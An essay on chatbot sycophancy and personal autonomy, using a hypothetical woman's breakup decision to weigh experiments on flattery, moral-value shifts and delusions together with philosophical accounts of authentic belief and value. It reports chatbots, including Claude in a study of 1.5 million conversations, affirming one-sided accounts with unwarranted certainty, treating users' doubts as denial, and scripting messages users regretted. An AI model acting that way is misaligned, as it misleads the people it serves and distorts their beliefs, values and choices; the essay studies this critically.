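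There is evidence that sycophancy can raise people's confidence in their political views as well as protect it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief conversations with chatbots told to be sycophantic made attitudes more extreme and more certain. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, a control group in the first experiment talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats, so the sycophantic chatbots weren't compared only with critical ones. The third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. The selection of evidence therefore seems to matter more than validation, as Batista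 and Griffiths would predict.

The best evidence against the spiral comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much to invest, how much to give a stranger and how much tax somebody owed. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A version told to be more sycophantic did this less, but still didn't push people significantly further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

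Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and allow for it, while still learning from what the chatbot tells them. Consistent with this, the chatbot made choices converge more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. They also point out that standard chatbots, which were not instructed to flatter, had no effect on attitudes in the political experiments.

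This is reassuring for many uses of chatbots, but less so for Ana's. A chatbot can know more than a participant does about tax or investment, so the participant can still learn from it after discounting the flattery. But it knows nothing about Ana's partner except what she typed. The participants also became more confident in their decisions even in tasks with no correct answer.

A warning about sycophancy should help users a lot if they have never thought of it, and shouldn't be needed if they already discount it accurately. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations. But it lowered their sense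 of being in the right by only 0.08, which could easily be chance, and had no clear effect on their willingness to make amends. Perhaps they felt understood, and the warning didn't change that. The warning also left out how often the chatbot agrees with users who are wrong, which Ana would need to know to correct her odds.

Ana could get some idea of whether the chatbot was just siding with her by describing the quarrel again from her partner's side. Naveed and Fain ran a similar test on 1,591 pairs of stories, each telling one conflict from opposite perspectives. The ordinary chatbot told both people they weren't in the wrong in 25% of pairs, and a strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%. If Ana's chatbot sided with the narrator each time, she would have no reason to move from 0.2. If it reached the same verdict both times, that would be mildly reassuring, though she would have written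 both descriptions.

A friend could do more, because a friend may have met him. But in another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, of 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their situation enough than those who had talked to the neutral one. The difference was small (0.26 standard deviations). Still, if agreement makes Ana less inclined to call a friend, it also keeps her from the evidence most likely to change her mind if she is wrong.

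### Reports of delusions

In the most serious cases, people have come to believe that they had made a great mathematical discovery or were living in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project. They also cite press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. An accountant with no history of mental illness came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his delusions continued to worsen.

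These are not clinical data, and we can't use them to estimate how common such delusions are or how many of these people would have developed them without a chatbot. Studies of chat logs show more about what happens in the conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages credited the user with something of grand significance. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that 29% of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15% of users' messages. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. But a better fit in a sample of people with delusions doesn't prove that chatbots caused the delusions.

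Sycophancy may not be the whole explanation either. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) takes the reinforcement of beliefs seriously, but argues that focusing on it can obscure a deeper change, in which constant affirmation alters a person's sense of reality. Ana's case is much more ordinary, because she only became too sure of a reasonable suspicion.

### Whether Ana's belief is still her own

Most accounts of ownership count Ana's belief as hers. It passes the tests drawn from Frankfurt and Bratman, since she wants to act on it and treats it as a reason. If it has become robust, it passes Sayre-McCord and Smith's too. It also meets Carter's condition, because she reasoned her way to it and could drop it if she learned how often the chatbot agrees.

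Guingrich and colleagues' idea of belief offloading gets closer to the problem, but it also needs adjusting, because Ana already suspected her partner and the chatbot only made her more confident. We can therefore call her initial confidence of 0.2 her own and attribute the rise to 0.8 to the chatbot's tendency to agree. She wouldn't have left at 0.2, so her choice depended on an increase in confidence that wasn't her own.

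This doesn't matter on Taylor's account, because nobody took over Ana's decision, but it does on Pugh's if Ana's partner is caring. If he really is manipulative, Ana's belief is true, she reasoned well from what she knew, and leaving serves her values. Pugh could still object that Ana was wrong about how reliable the chatbot was, and that this mistake was material because correcting it would have changed her decision. That objection works for Ana, who had a definite view of the chatbot's reliability, but less well for someone who never thought about it and simply felt surer each time the chatbot agreed.

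A condition on the evidence would cover both of them. The evidence that raised a person's confidence should have been likely to turn out differently if the belief had been false, and her confidence should have risen only as far as that difference warrants. Ana's odds quadrupled with each answer, although the answers warranted no change.

Accounts based on endorsement or robustness need this condition if "her own" is to mean more than "characteristic of her". Sayre-McCord and Smith already require an autonomous person's beliefs to respond to reasons, but they would have to add that this chatbot's yes only looked like a reason. Carter could derive the condition from his notion of competence, which requires a person to be well placed to find the truth, but he would also have to stop treating the ease of shedding a belief as enough. Enoch's lucky archer suggests a similar addition. We can ask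 whether Ana left the man because he was a manipulator, as well as whether she lived up to her commitments because the choice was hers. His manipulation was not why she left, since she would have left a caring man after the same two answers.

Ana's case raises a problem about autonomy as well as knowledge. Taylor could reply that it concerns only knowledge, since Pritchard already denies that we can get knowledge from a source that could easily have been wrong. But Ana wanted her decision to depend on what her partner was like, and because the chatbot agrees with everyone, her decision depended on which of her doubts she happened to type that night. She wasn't governing her life in the way she meant to, though she still had the final say, so her sister would have no more right to hide the car keys than before.

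The condition applies to friends who take our side as well as to chatbots, so it may also seem too demanding. A friend who always tells Ana she is right gives her no better evidence than the chatbot does. The difference is that most of us know which of our friends do this. Ana can meet the condition even if her evidence is wrong. A fair-minded friend who knows her partner well may misjudge him, but that friend would probably have said something else about a different man. The messages that Ana's cousin forged in the earlier example don't meet the condition, however carefully Ana examined them, because they would have read the same whatever her partner was like.

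## Whether values changed in conversation can be authentic

In another version of the story, Ana's opinion of her partner never changes. She puts the probability that he is manipulative at 0.2, as her evidence supports, and she still does when she packs her bags. But over one long evening the chatbot has persuaded her that manipulation is unforgivable. Living with a manipulative partner used to count −20 for her, and now it counts −50. The expected worth of staying is therefore:

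10 × 0.8 − 50 × 0.2 = −2

Leaving is still worth 0, so she leaves. That afternoon, staying was worth +4.

She did the same thing when a false claim about silent men raised her probability to 0.5. In that case we could measure her loss by her own values, because they had stayed the same. This time she need not believe anything false, and whether she lost anything depends on which values we use. Leaving made her worse off by 4 according to her afternoon values, but better off by 2 according to her midnight values. So we can't tell whether leaving deprived Ana of what Enoch calls non-alienation until we know which set of values is really hers.

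Some people would say that "manipulation is unforgivable" can itself be false, in which case Ana has a false belief after all. Killmister argues in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* that a mistaken moral belief reduces a person's autonomy only if it leads her away from something she is committed to. If Ana has always meant to give people a second chance, a mistaken belief that manipulation is unforgivable makes her break that commitment. If she has no such commitment, the mistake doesn't reduce her autonomy.

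### Where the value came from

Carter's Ann and Beth share their names with two philosophers in an older example by Alfred Mele. Mele's Ann works very long hours and loves it. Beth likes philosophy but wants time for other things, until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth then works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, is glad to. She passes Frankfurt's test, since she wants to have the desires she now has, but most people doubt that she governs herself as Ann does.

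Mele thinks the problem with Beth's values is how she got them. On his account, a person is compelled to have a value if she got it in a way that bypassed her control over her own mind, she can't in practice give it up, she didn't arrange the bypassing herself, and she has no other values that would support it, except ones she was also compelled to have. Ana isn't compelled in this sense, because she read the chatbot's arguments and thought about them, and she could still change her mind. Her long-standing refusal to let anyone push her around also supports the new value.

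The account works less well for children, who take in many values before they can assess any. Mele's example is a child whose parents describe hell so vividly that he can never again question whether God exists. Killmister agrees that this undermines the child's autonomy, but points out that parents also instil love for the family, respect for other people's needs and the habit of asking for evidence, which most adults couldn't give up either.

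Killmister imagines a young woman, Julie, whose partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. Julie leaves him because her parents taught her very early that a woman's worth doesn't depend on her looks. She can now defend this value with good arguments, but she learned to care about good arguments in the same way. Killmister concludes that Mele would have to count Julie's decision as non-autonomous, which seems wrong.

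John Christman looks instead at how the person herself would regard the value. In his early work, he asked whether she would have resisted the process that gave it to her. He now asks whether she would feel alienated from the value if she reflected, without distortion, on it and its history. Pugh objects, as Carter did to a similar test for beliefs, that this test depends too much on how people feel about a source. In Pugh's example, a well-researched speech convinces Alex to support a different policy. Alex feels alienated from his new preference because he loathes the speaker, but the preference is hardly less his own for that reason.

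Pugh also objects that we often don't know where our values came from. Ana has an unusual advantage here because she can reread the whole conversation, while hardly anyone has a record of how they came to care about loyalty. But she can't learn from the transcript why the chatbot argued as it did, or what it would have written to a woman who sounded as if she wanted to stay.

Killmister compares Julie with Meredith, who decides to have breast implants after her partner makes the same suggestion. If sexist standards of beauty have shaped Meredith thoroughly enough, she may approve of the upbringing that gave her those standards, and so pass Christman's test. Many critics think this refutes Christman, but Killmister disagrees, because if the standards shaped only part of Meredith, she can judge them by the rest of her values, and if they shaped all of her, she has no truer self underneath.

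She thinks his test is too weak. On her account, the more a person endorses a value, the more fully it is her own, provided she would still endorse it if she knew its whole history and the relevant facts about the world. Meredith would have to know how such standards of beauty arose and what they tend to do to women. Ana would have to know that the chatbot had heard only her side, and whether its training had taught it to please her.

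This test suits Ana's case better than Mele's or Christman's, but it depends on what she would endorse if she knew everything relevant. Learning all that might change her values, and the test is meant to identify the ones she already has. Killmister admits that it is usually hard to know what someone would endorse under these conditions. She treats autonomy as a matter of degree along several dimensions, so we can still say something about Ana's autonomy when the answer on one dimension is uncertain.

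Natalie Stoljar, who defends a substantive account, would look at the content of the value, because she thinks people lack autonomy when they act on false and oppressive norms. "Manipulation is unforgivable" is hardly oppressive, so she would consider Ana autonomous. But suppose Ana's evidence had supported a probability of 0.5 that her partner was manipulative, and the chatbot had persuaded her that a loving woman forgives almost anything, so that a manipulative partner counted only −5. Staying would then have been worth +2.5 instead of −5. Ana would have stayed because of an oppressive norm, and Stoljar would not consider that choice autonomous.

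Stoljar could say that Ana lost autonomy in the second conversation but not in the first, even if the chatbot used the same methods in both. Killmister objects that Stoljar never explains how an oppressive norm interferes with self-government. Without that explanation, Stoljar is just defining autonomy as freedom from such norms.

### Whether the value fits the rest of her

Pugh thinks a value's authenticity depends on whether it coheres with the rest of a person's character, not on its origin. He adapts this theory from Laura Waddell Ekstrom. In his version, a preference coheres if the person has sufficient reason to keep it, given her other preferences and what she rationally believes. Such preferences can represent her because they tend to last and she can defend them. People can still change, but Pugh expects authentic change to be gradual, like rebuilding a raft at sea, where each new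 plank has to fit the old ones.

Beliefs about what is valuable have to be rational too. Someone with severe depression may remain certain that her life has no worth, whatever evidence she sees that people care about her. Pugh doubts that she is autonomous when she acts on this belief, even if she endorses what she does.

Pugh accepts that, on this account, the brainwashed Beth is autonomous because all her new values fit together. He imagines that she later needs an operation to prevent paralysis, which would probably lower her IQ by about five points. The old Beth would have agreed at once, but the new one refuses because philosophy now matters to her more than anything else. Pugh thinks she can clearly make this decision autonomously. He suggests that our unease about Beth is about responsibility and identity rather than autonomy. Her actions express who she now is, though it may be unfair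 to hold her accountable for them.

He also argues that if unchosen values made Beth non-autonomous, no one would be autonomous, because we all got our first values without choosing them. But Beth differs importantly from a child because she already had an adult's values, which the brainwashers destroyed.

Pugh's view also oddly implies that a thorough manipulator damages autonomy less than a careless one. If the brainwashers had changed only Beth's attitude to work, the new attitude would have clashed with her love of free weekends, and Pugh could have called it inauthentic. But they changed all her values, so there is no clash. And if coherent values have authority partly because they last, it is hard to see why Beth's new values should have any the morning after the brainwashing.

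The chatbot changed Ana less drastically, and her new value easily passes the coherence test. She already cared about loyalty and about not letting anyone push her around, and the chatbot only changed how much weight she gave each. Pugh gives people latitude in how they weigh their values. He describes Jim, who values both a medical career and time with his family. Jim judges family time slightly more valuable but pursues the career anyway. Pugh says Jim can still be autonomous because he has good enough reasons for either choice.

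So we can't tell from coherence whether Ana struck the balance herself. Suppose the chatbot got her to −50 by repeating that strong women don't stay. Pugh counts this as manipulation, but he thinks it undermines her autonomy only if she doesn't endorse the resulting desire, or if her endorsement doesn't fit the rest of her character. Ana's endorsement does fit, so he seems to have no objection to the result. His view is too lenient, because a taunt about women who give up too soon could have tipped the balance the other way just as easily.

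### Values she may have had all along

Perhaps Ana's real figure was always −50, and the −20 she would have given earlier was a mistake about her own values. On some views of authenticity, a person's true values already exist and she has to discover them. The chatbot would then have improved Ana's self-knowledge without changing her values.

Some people feel that a chatbot can help with this. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for a month. An AI system then inferred their values from the messages, predicted how they would answer questions, and explained its conclusions to them. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. But its predictions agreed only moderately with their own answers to a standard questionnaire. It overestimated how much they cared about independence of thought and action, and underestimated how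 much they cared about tradition. Some participants also complained that it made too much of whatever they happened to mention.

A chatbot that mostly hears from Ana after quarrels could make the same mistake. It would read a lot about her hurt and little about the Sunday mornings when she was glad to be there. If it then told her that self-respect was her deepest value, she might well recognise herself in the description, because self-respect is one of her values.

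Her life before the conversation is a better guide. If she once ended a close friendship over a single manipulative lie, she may well have held the −50 value for years. If she has forgiven several people for worse, the chatbot probably gave her a new value.

Discovering a value is also different from approving of it. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister discusses people who think one of their attitudes is unreasonable but still see it as part of who they are. She calls this "authentic alienation". In one example, Sally is afraid of flying, though she knows that planes are safer than the car she drives every day. She regards the fear as an important part of herself, so she takes it as a good reason to spend her holidays within driving distance.

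Killmister thinks philosophers have missed such cases because they treat endorsement as one thing. She separates judging an attitude reasonable from treating it as a reason to act. Sally treats her attitude as a reason to act without judging it reasonable. Killmister calls her partly autonomous, because Sally governs herself when she acts on what she takes to be a reason but falls short of her own standards.

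Ana could end up like Sally. She might see friends forgive manipulative partners and live happily with them, decide that −50 is excessive, and still say, "I'm just someone who can't forgive it." Under Christman's test, the value might not count as hers because she feels alienated from it, although it is plainly part of her. She could also have the opposite problem on the night of the conversation if she found the chatbot's argument convincing but didn't yet care much about its conclusion.

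Pugh answers that Killmister's cases depend on the idea of a fixed self that people discover. If people instead shape themselves by what they judge to be good, an attitude that someone judges unreasonable isn't part of her authentic self. And even if people do have a fixed self, someone would need to explain why living by it is good. A patient with severe anorexia may feel that refusing to eat expresses who she truly is, but her reason to live by that self would have to be very strong to outweigh her survival.

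### Moral judgments that moved and stayed

Experiments can show how easily a chatbot changes people's evaluations and how long the changes last, though they can't settle which account is right. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does poor work and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations the chatbot tried to change their rating, and in the other four it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

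The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a side at random.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

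Both changes were statistically significant and lasted. Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the further change in the ratings was small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot hadn't been told to change how much punishment participants thought people deserved, and its effect on those views was weaker and less consistent.

A small shift can matter to someone who is close to a decision. If Ana's initial probability had been 0.3, she would have left once she rated a manipulative partner worse than about −23, instead of −20.

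The chatbot's arguments may not explain all of the change in ratings. Someone who rates an act unusually high or low tends to give a more average rating the next time, even if no one argues with her. The chatbot always pushed extreme ratings towards the middle, so this drift would look like persuasion. It wouldn't show up in the neutral conversations, where high and low ratings were mixed together. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. But the neutral conversations also weren't about the acts, so some of the change may have come from spending five minutes thinking about the acts.

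The participants were young people recruited through the University of Hong Kong, and the researchers had picked acts that people in an earlier test found only moderately immoral. It is easier to change someone's mind about a selfish teammate than about cruelty. A new verdict on one act also need not reflect a new value. A participant who became more lenient towards the manager may care about fairness as much as before but have thought of a reason why the promotion wasn't so unfair.

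Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because they rated the persuasive chatbot as likeable and as convincing as the neutral one. This is weak evidence, since people can like someone who is openly trying to persuade them. The researchers also contrast the lasting effect with earlier findings that people stop conforming to a group's opinion within about three days. But going along with a group is different from hearing an argument. A good argument should have a lasting effect, and the ratings don't show how good the chatbot's arguments were.

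### Priorities that moved and went back

A chatbot can also affect what people care about without arguing for anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas. In one, a man must decide whether to take a better job in another city when his partner likes where they live. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma, then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help people think, recommend nothing and promote no values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

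The questionnaire compares personal values, such as success and independence, with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. At first all the groups favoured social values. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups had moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers, on a scale from 1 to 6, and each chatbot group's average now favoured personal values. Most of the change came from participants valuing success and influence more, while their concern for others hardly fell. By the end of the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared.

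The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which side people's advice favoured, so we don't know whether the shift changed any recommendation. The dilemmas were also other people's, so participants had no personal stake in them.

A brief shift may still be more troubling than a lasting one if someone acts during it. Suppose manipulation counts −50 for Ana only on the night she talks to the chatbot, and returns to −20 by the weekend. If she leaves her partner that night, she leaves a man she would have wanted to stay with under the values she held the day before and will hold for years afterwards. If the change had lasted, she would at least still agree with her decision later. Waiting a week before acting would protect her only from the brief shift.

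Chatbots can also influence people by suggesting what to write. Rahman and colleagues describe research in which people wrote about a public issue with an AI assistant that favoured one side, and afterwards reported opinions closer to that side. Most hadn't noticed any influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. An interactive assistant changed opinions more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which people's attitudes shifted even though the researchers had warned them that the assistant was biased.

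One possible explanation is that people partly work out what they think from what they have written. If a chatbot drafts "I could never forgive this" for Ana and she sends it, she may later take the sentence as evidence of how she feels. Having to defend it to her partner could also strengthen her commitment to it. These studies measured opinions on particular issues, though, and a person can change her mind about an issue without changing her values.

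The failed warnings are relevant to Christman's and Killmister's tests of whether a value would survive knowledge of its origin. The people in these experiments knew something about where their opinions came from, but their opinions changed anyway. They may have weighed the suggestions and agreed with them, or the warning may not have affected the part of their thinking that the assistant influenced. A general warning also provides much less than the full knowledge Killmister has in mind. So if Ana says, "I know the chatbot talked me into this, and I still believe it," that is only weak evidence that her belief is authentic.

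### What would make the change her own

People often change their values for good reasons, and often because of something another person said. If a doctor or friend can persuade someone to change their values without undermining their autonomy, the same arguments are also legitimate when a chatbot makes them.

Suppose the chatbot asked Ana what living with a manipulative man would be like. She had been imagining a few bad evenings a month, but as she answered, she realised that she would start to doubt her own memory and stop telling her friends things. She decided that −20 was far too mild and changed it to −50. Now suppose the chatbot instead told her repeatedly, in different words, that manipulation is unforgivable, and by the end she agreed and changed the value to −50. In either case, the new value may fit the rest of her character, and she may still hold it after rereading the transcript.

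In the first conversation, the change depended on Ana. If she had found that she could shrug off such treatment, as some people can, she would have kept the milder figure. In the second conversation, the change depended on which sentence the chatbot repeated. The chatbot that always agreed failed a similar condition for evidence, because its answers should have varied with what her partner was like. Values don't have to match a fact about him, but they should respond to her experience and to other things she cares about. This responsiveness comes in degrees, and it doesn't matter whether anyone intended to change her.

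She could test it by asking the chatbot to make its best case that manipulation is sometimes forgivable. If her figure moves to −10 after that and back to −50 when she rereads the first conversation, it depends on whatever she read last. If she finds the opposing case fair but still thinks of the friends she would stop confiding in, she has better grounds for calling the value her own.

The fact that a value lasts is much weaker evidence that it is authentic. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on whether their first rating was above or below 5, and both changes lasted at least two weeks. Nobody would choose to form her values by that rule. But a value that fades within an hour probably wasn't one of a person's deeper values.

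Reflection is better evidence, but people are good at inventing reasons. Killmister retells a story from the hypnotist Albert Moll, who told a hypnotised man to wrap a flowerpot in a cloth after waking, put it on a sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so, then explained that the plant had looked cold, that the sofa was near the fire, and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his bright idea. Killmister uses the story against philosophers who think people are autonomous if they are willing to stand behind their actions. Ana could explain just as fluently why manipulation is unforgivable, especially after a chatbot had given her the explanation.

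We can learn even less from a lack of regret, because Ana would judge her decision by the values she has now. If manipulation still counts −50 for her, she will be glad she left, however she came to feel that way. Beth, who was brainwashed, doesn't miss her weekends either. Regret is more informative. Pugh mentions patients who recovered from anorexia and regretted the values that had led them to refuse treatment, which is some reason to doubt that those values were ever really theirs. But regret can mislead too, since Ana might regret leaving only because she is lonely.

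She may learn more from her next relationship. Suppose a year later a new partner tells her a manipulative lie, admits it the same evening and is ashamed of it. If she forgives him without much struggle, −50 was probably never her own figure. If she can't trust him again, despite having heard the case for forgiveness from people she respects, the value is probably hers, even if she first read it in a chatbot's reply.

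## What 1.5 million real conversations show

Ana can learn from her next relationship whether she really finds manipulation unforgivable, but researchers who want to know how often chatbots distort people's beliefs and values usually have only the conversations to go on. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the main attempt so far to find out, analysed about 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, the website where the public uses Claude.

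### What counts as disempowerment

The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic, or her actions are misaligned with her values. A conversation disempowers her if it moves her in any of these directions. The number of options she has doesn't matter, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is not disempowered in this sense.

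The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could lead him to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or it could leave his factual beliefs unchanged but press him, without his noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Or he might know the forest and want to protect it, but run short of time and ask the chatbot to write his public comment, which then fails to express his position. A chatbot that pressed him into caring more about the forest could disempower him too.

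Much ordinary use of chatbots isn't disempowering on this definition. Children defer to their parents, and some adults willingly give another person authority over them, but deference disempowers people only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or misaligned actions. So when Ana takes a chatbot's word about ibuprofen and warfarin, she isn't disempowered if the answer is right. Losing a skill isn't disempowering either, unless the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on that judgment. People who can no longer steer by the stars but have GPS aren't disempowered. A change in behaviour isn't enough either, since people usually design technology to change behaviour.

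### Why they measured potential

A transcript of Ana's conversation would show what she asked and what the chatbot answered, but probably not whether she has always refused to live with a manipulative man, or whether her partner is one. So Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who could disempower her patient because she controls prescriptions and shapes what he understands about his health. Whether she does depends on whether she acts in what he considers his best interest.

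The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with no apparent relevance to the question, such as plain coding help, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as a user's distress or emotional attachment to the chatbot. To protect privacy, software grouped similar conversations and summarized them, and the researchers read only the summaries.

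To check the ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less informative because there are only four levels, and someone who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases. In a separate check, the screening model filtered out about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

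### How often it happened

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In the sample, 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, had severe reality distortion potential. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these.

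The true rate could be quite different. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce about 1,100 cases, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to rule out a 1% error rate. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

The differences between topics are probably more trustworthy because they are large. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations.

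Ana's conversation would probably not have counted as severe. Most of the severe examples in the instructions for rating reality distortion run to dozens of messages. A single answer can qualify if it confirms something extremely implausible when the stakes are high, but romantic decisions are classed as medium stakes. Ana asked once about a plausible suspicion and got a confident yes. That sounds mild or moderate, yet she ended her relationship because of it. The severe rate therefore reflects how far conversations went more than how much depended on them.

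### Partners, verdicts and scripts

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. The most common subject of these distortions was what went on in another person's mind. One group of conversations closely resembles Ana's. Hearing only one side, Claude called spouses' behaviour "gaslighting" or "textbook abuse" and said it was "100% certain". The users described their spouses in increasingly absolute terms and planned confrontations or ways to leave. When some users corrected Claude's picture or admitted to mixed feelings, Claude typically took this as a sign that they were minimising the abuse.

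This last detail doesn't fit Anthropic's own account of the findings, which is that Claude wasn't pushing people in a certain direction and that people gave up control voluntarily while Claude obliged. That account fits most of the summaries well, since users kept asking "what should I do?" and accepting the answer. But a chatbot that turns a user's doubts about leaving into a reason to leave is doing more than obliging her. Taylor's direct question was whether Ana would get a fair answer if she asked about innocent explanations, and these users apparently often didn't get one. Some of them may have been minimising abuse, but Claude couldn't know that from hearing only their side.

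When the risk was to people's actions, Claude usually wrote a complete script. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to say before nearly every message to someone they were romantically interested in, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and told them when to send each message, for example after three or four hours. Users changed little or nothing in what Claude wrote. In another group, of about 50 cases, users sent partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately, writing "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition."

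A person can use a message drafted by AI and still act autonomously. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) proposes that relying on AI can preserve autonomy if the person freely asks for or endorses the guidance, her own goals shape it, and she evaluates it before adopting it. A woman who has known for a year that she wants to leave, and who rewrites the chatbot's draft until it sounds right, meets all three conditions. The users who asked for a line and sent it straight away clearly met the first condition but hardly the third. They kept what Enoch calls sovereignty, because they could have chosen not to send it. But *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) notes that having the final choice over whether to use an AI-written text doesn't by itself show that a person controls what she does with it.

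### What regret can show

Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment "actualized" when a transcript contains signs that it happened. They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and actualized action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270. They found no actualized value judgment distortion.

The standards behind these figures differ. A case counts as reality distortion if the user says she has become convinced of something false or unfounded, or has acted on it. For actions and values, she must also regret or disown what she did or came to believe, and connect it to the chatbot.

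But people may regret an action only because it turned out badly. Suppose Ana sends a harsh message that the chatbot wrote, and her partner blocks her number. She regrets sending it, but perhaps she meant every word and only misjudged how he would react. The instructions are meant to exclude such cases, since the rater must not count a choice that the user weighed and made herself, even if the outcome was poor. Yet their examples of regret that does count include a user who says she sent the drafted message and now her relationship is damaged. Her statement shows that the outcome was bad, but not whether the message expressed her values.

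"It wasn't me" is better evidence, because it is about whether the message was the sender's own. But people are quicker to disown what they did when it fails. If Ana's partner had read the message and apologised, she might have been proud of it, even though the words would have been no more hers. To separate regret that a message wasn't one's own from regret that it failed, researchers would have to ask people about the messages that worked.

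About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe action distortion potential, and only about 270 of them contained regret of the required kind. The rest probably include some with people who were glad they had asked and some with people who regretted it later without telling Claude. Because this later regret would go uncounted, Sharma and colleagues think their figures are likely to be a lower bound. That is plausible, but counting any regret that was only about a bad outcome would inflate them.

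### Changes that nobody regrets

We can conclude very little from the failure to find any distorted values. To count as a case, a user had to adopt a value because of Claude and then reject it in the same transcript. If Ana came to believe that manipulation is unforgivable and still believes it, she wouldn't count. Neither would the brainwashed Beth, who is glad to work such long hours. Beth could even feel clarity or relief and say "I've decided", which the instructions list as signs of legitimate development. So the more completely a conversation replaced someone's values, the less likely this method would be to detect it.

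Nobody had confirmed that the values detector could identify a real case, either. The researchers used a handful of genuine examples to adjust their detectors for false beliefs and regretted actions, but they couldn't find any for values. The values detector must flag cases occasionally, because the researchers report user ratings for flagged cases in a separate set of conversations.

Evidence of a successful change of values could still exist outside the conversation, for instance in Ana's old diary or a questionnaire she had filled in the week before. Rahman and colleagues could detect a brief shift in people's priorities only because they had measured those priorities beforehand. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict whose priorities had shifted, so asking them how they felt about the conversation would have missed the shift. But comparing values before and after shows only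 that they changed. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can change their values through honest reflection, so researchers would still have to find out what the person was responding to.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that someone who has gradually handed over her judgment may be entirely satisfied with this, so her apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy. It recommends looking at how she decides, including whether she had real alternatives and could have disagreed.

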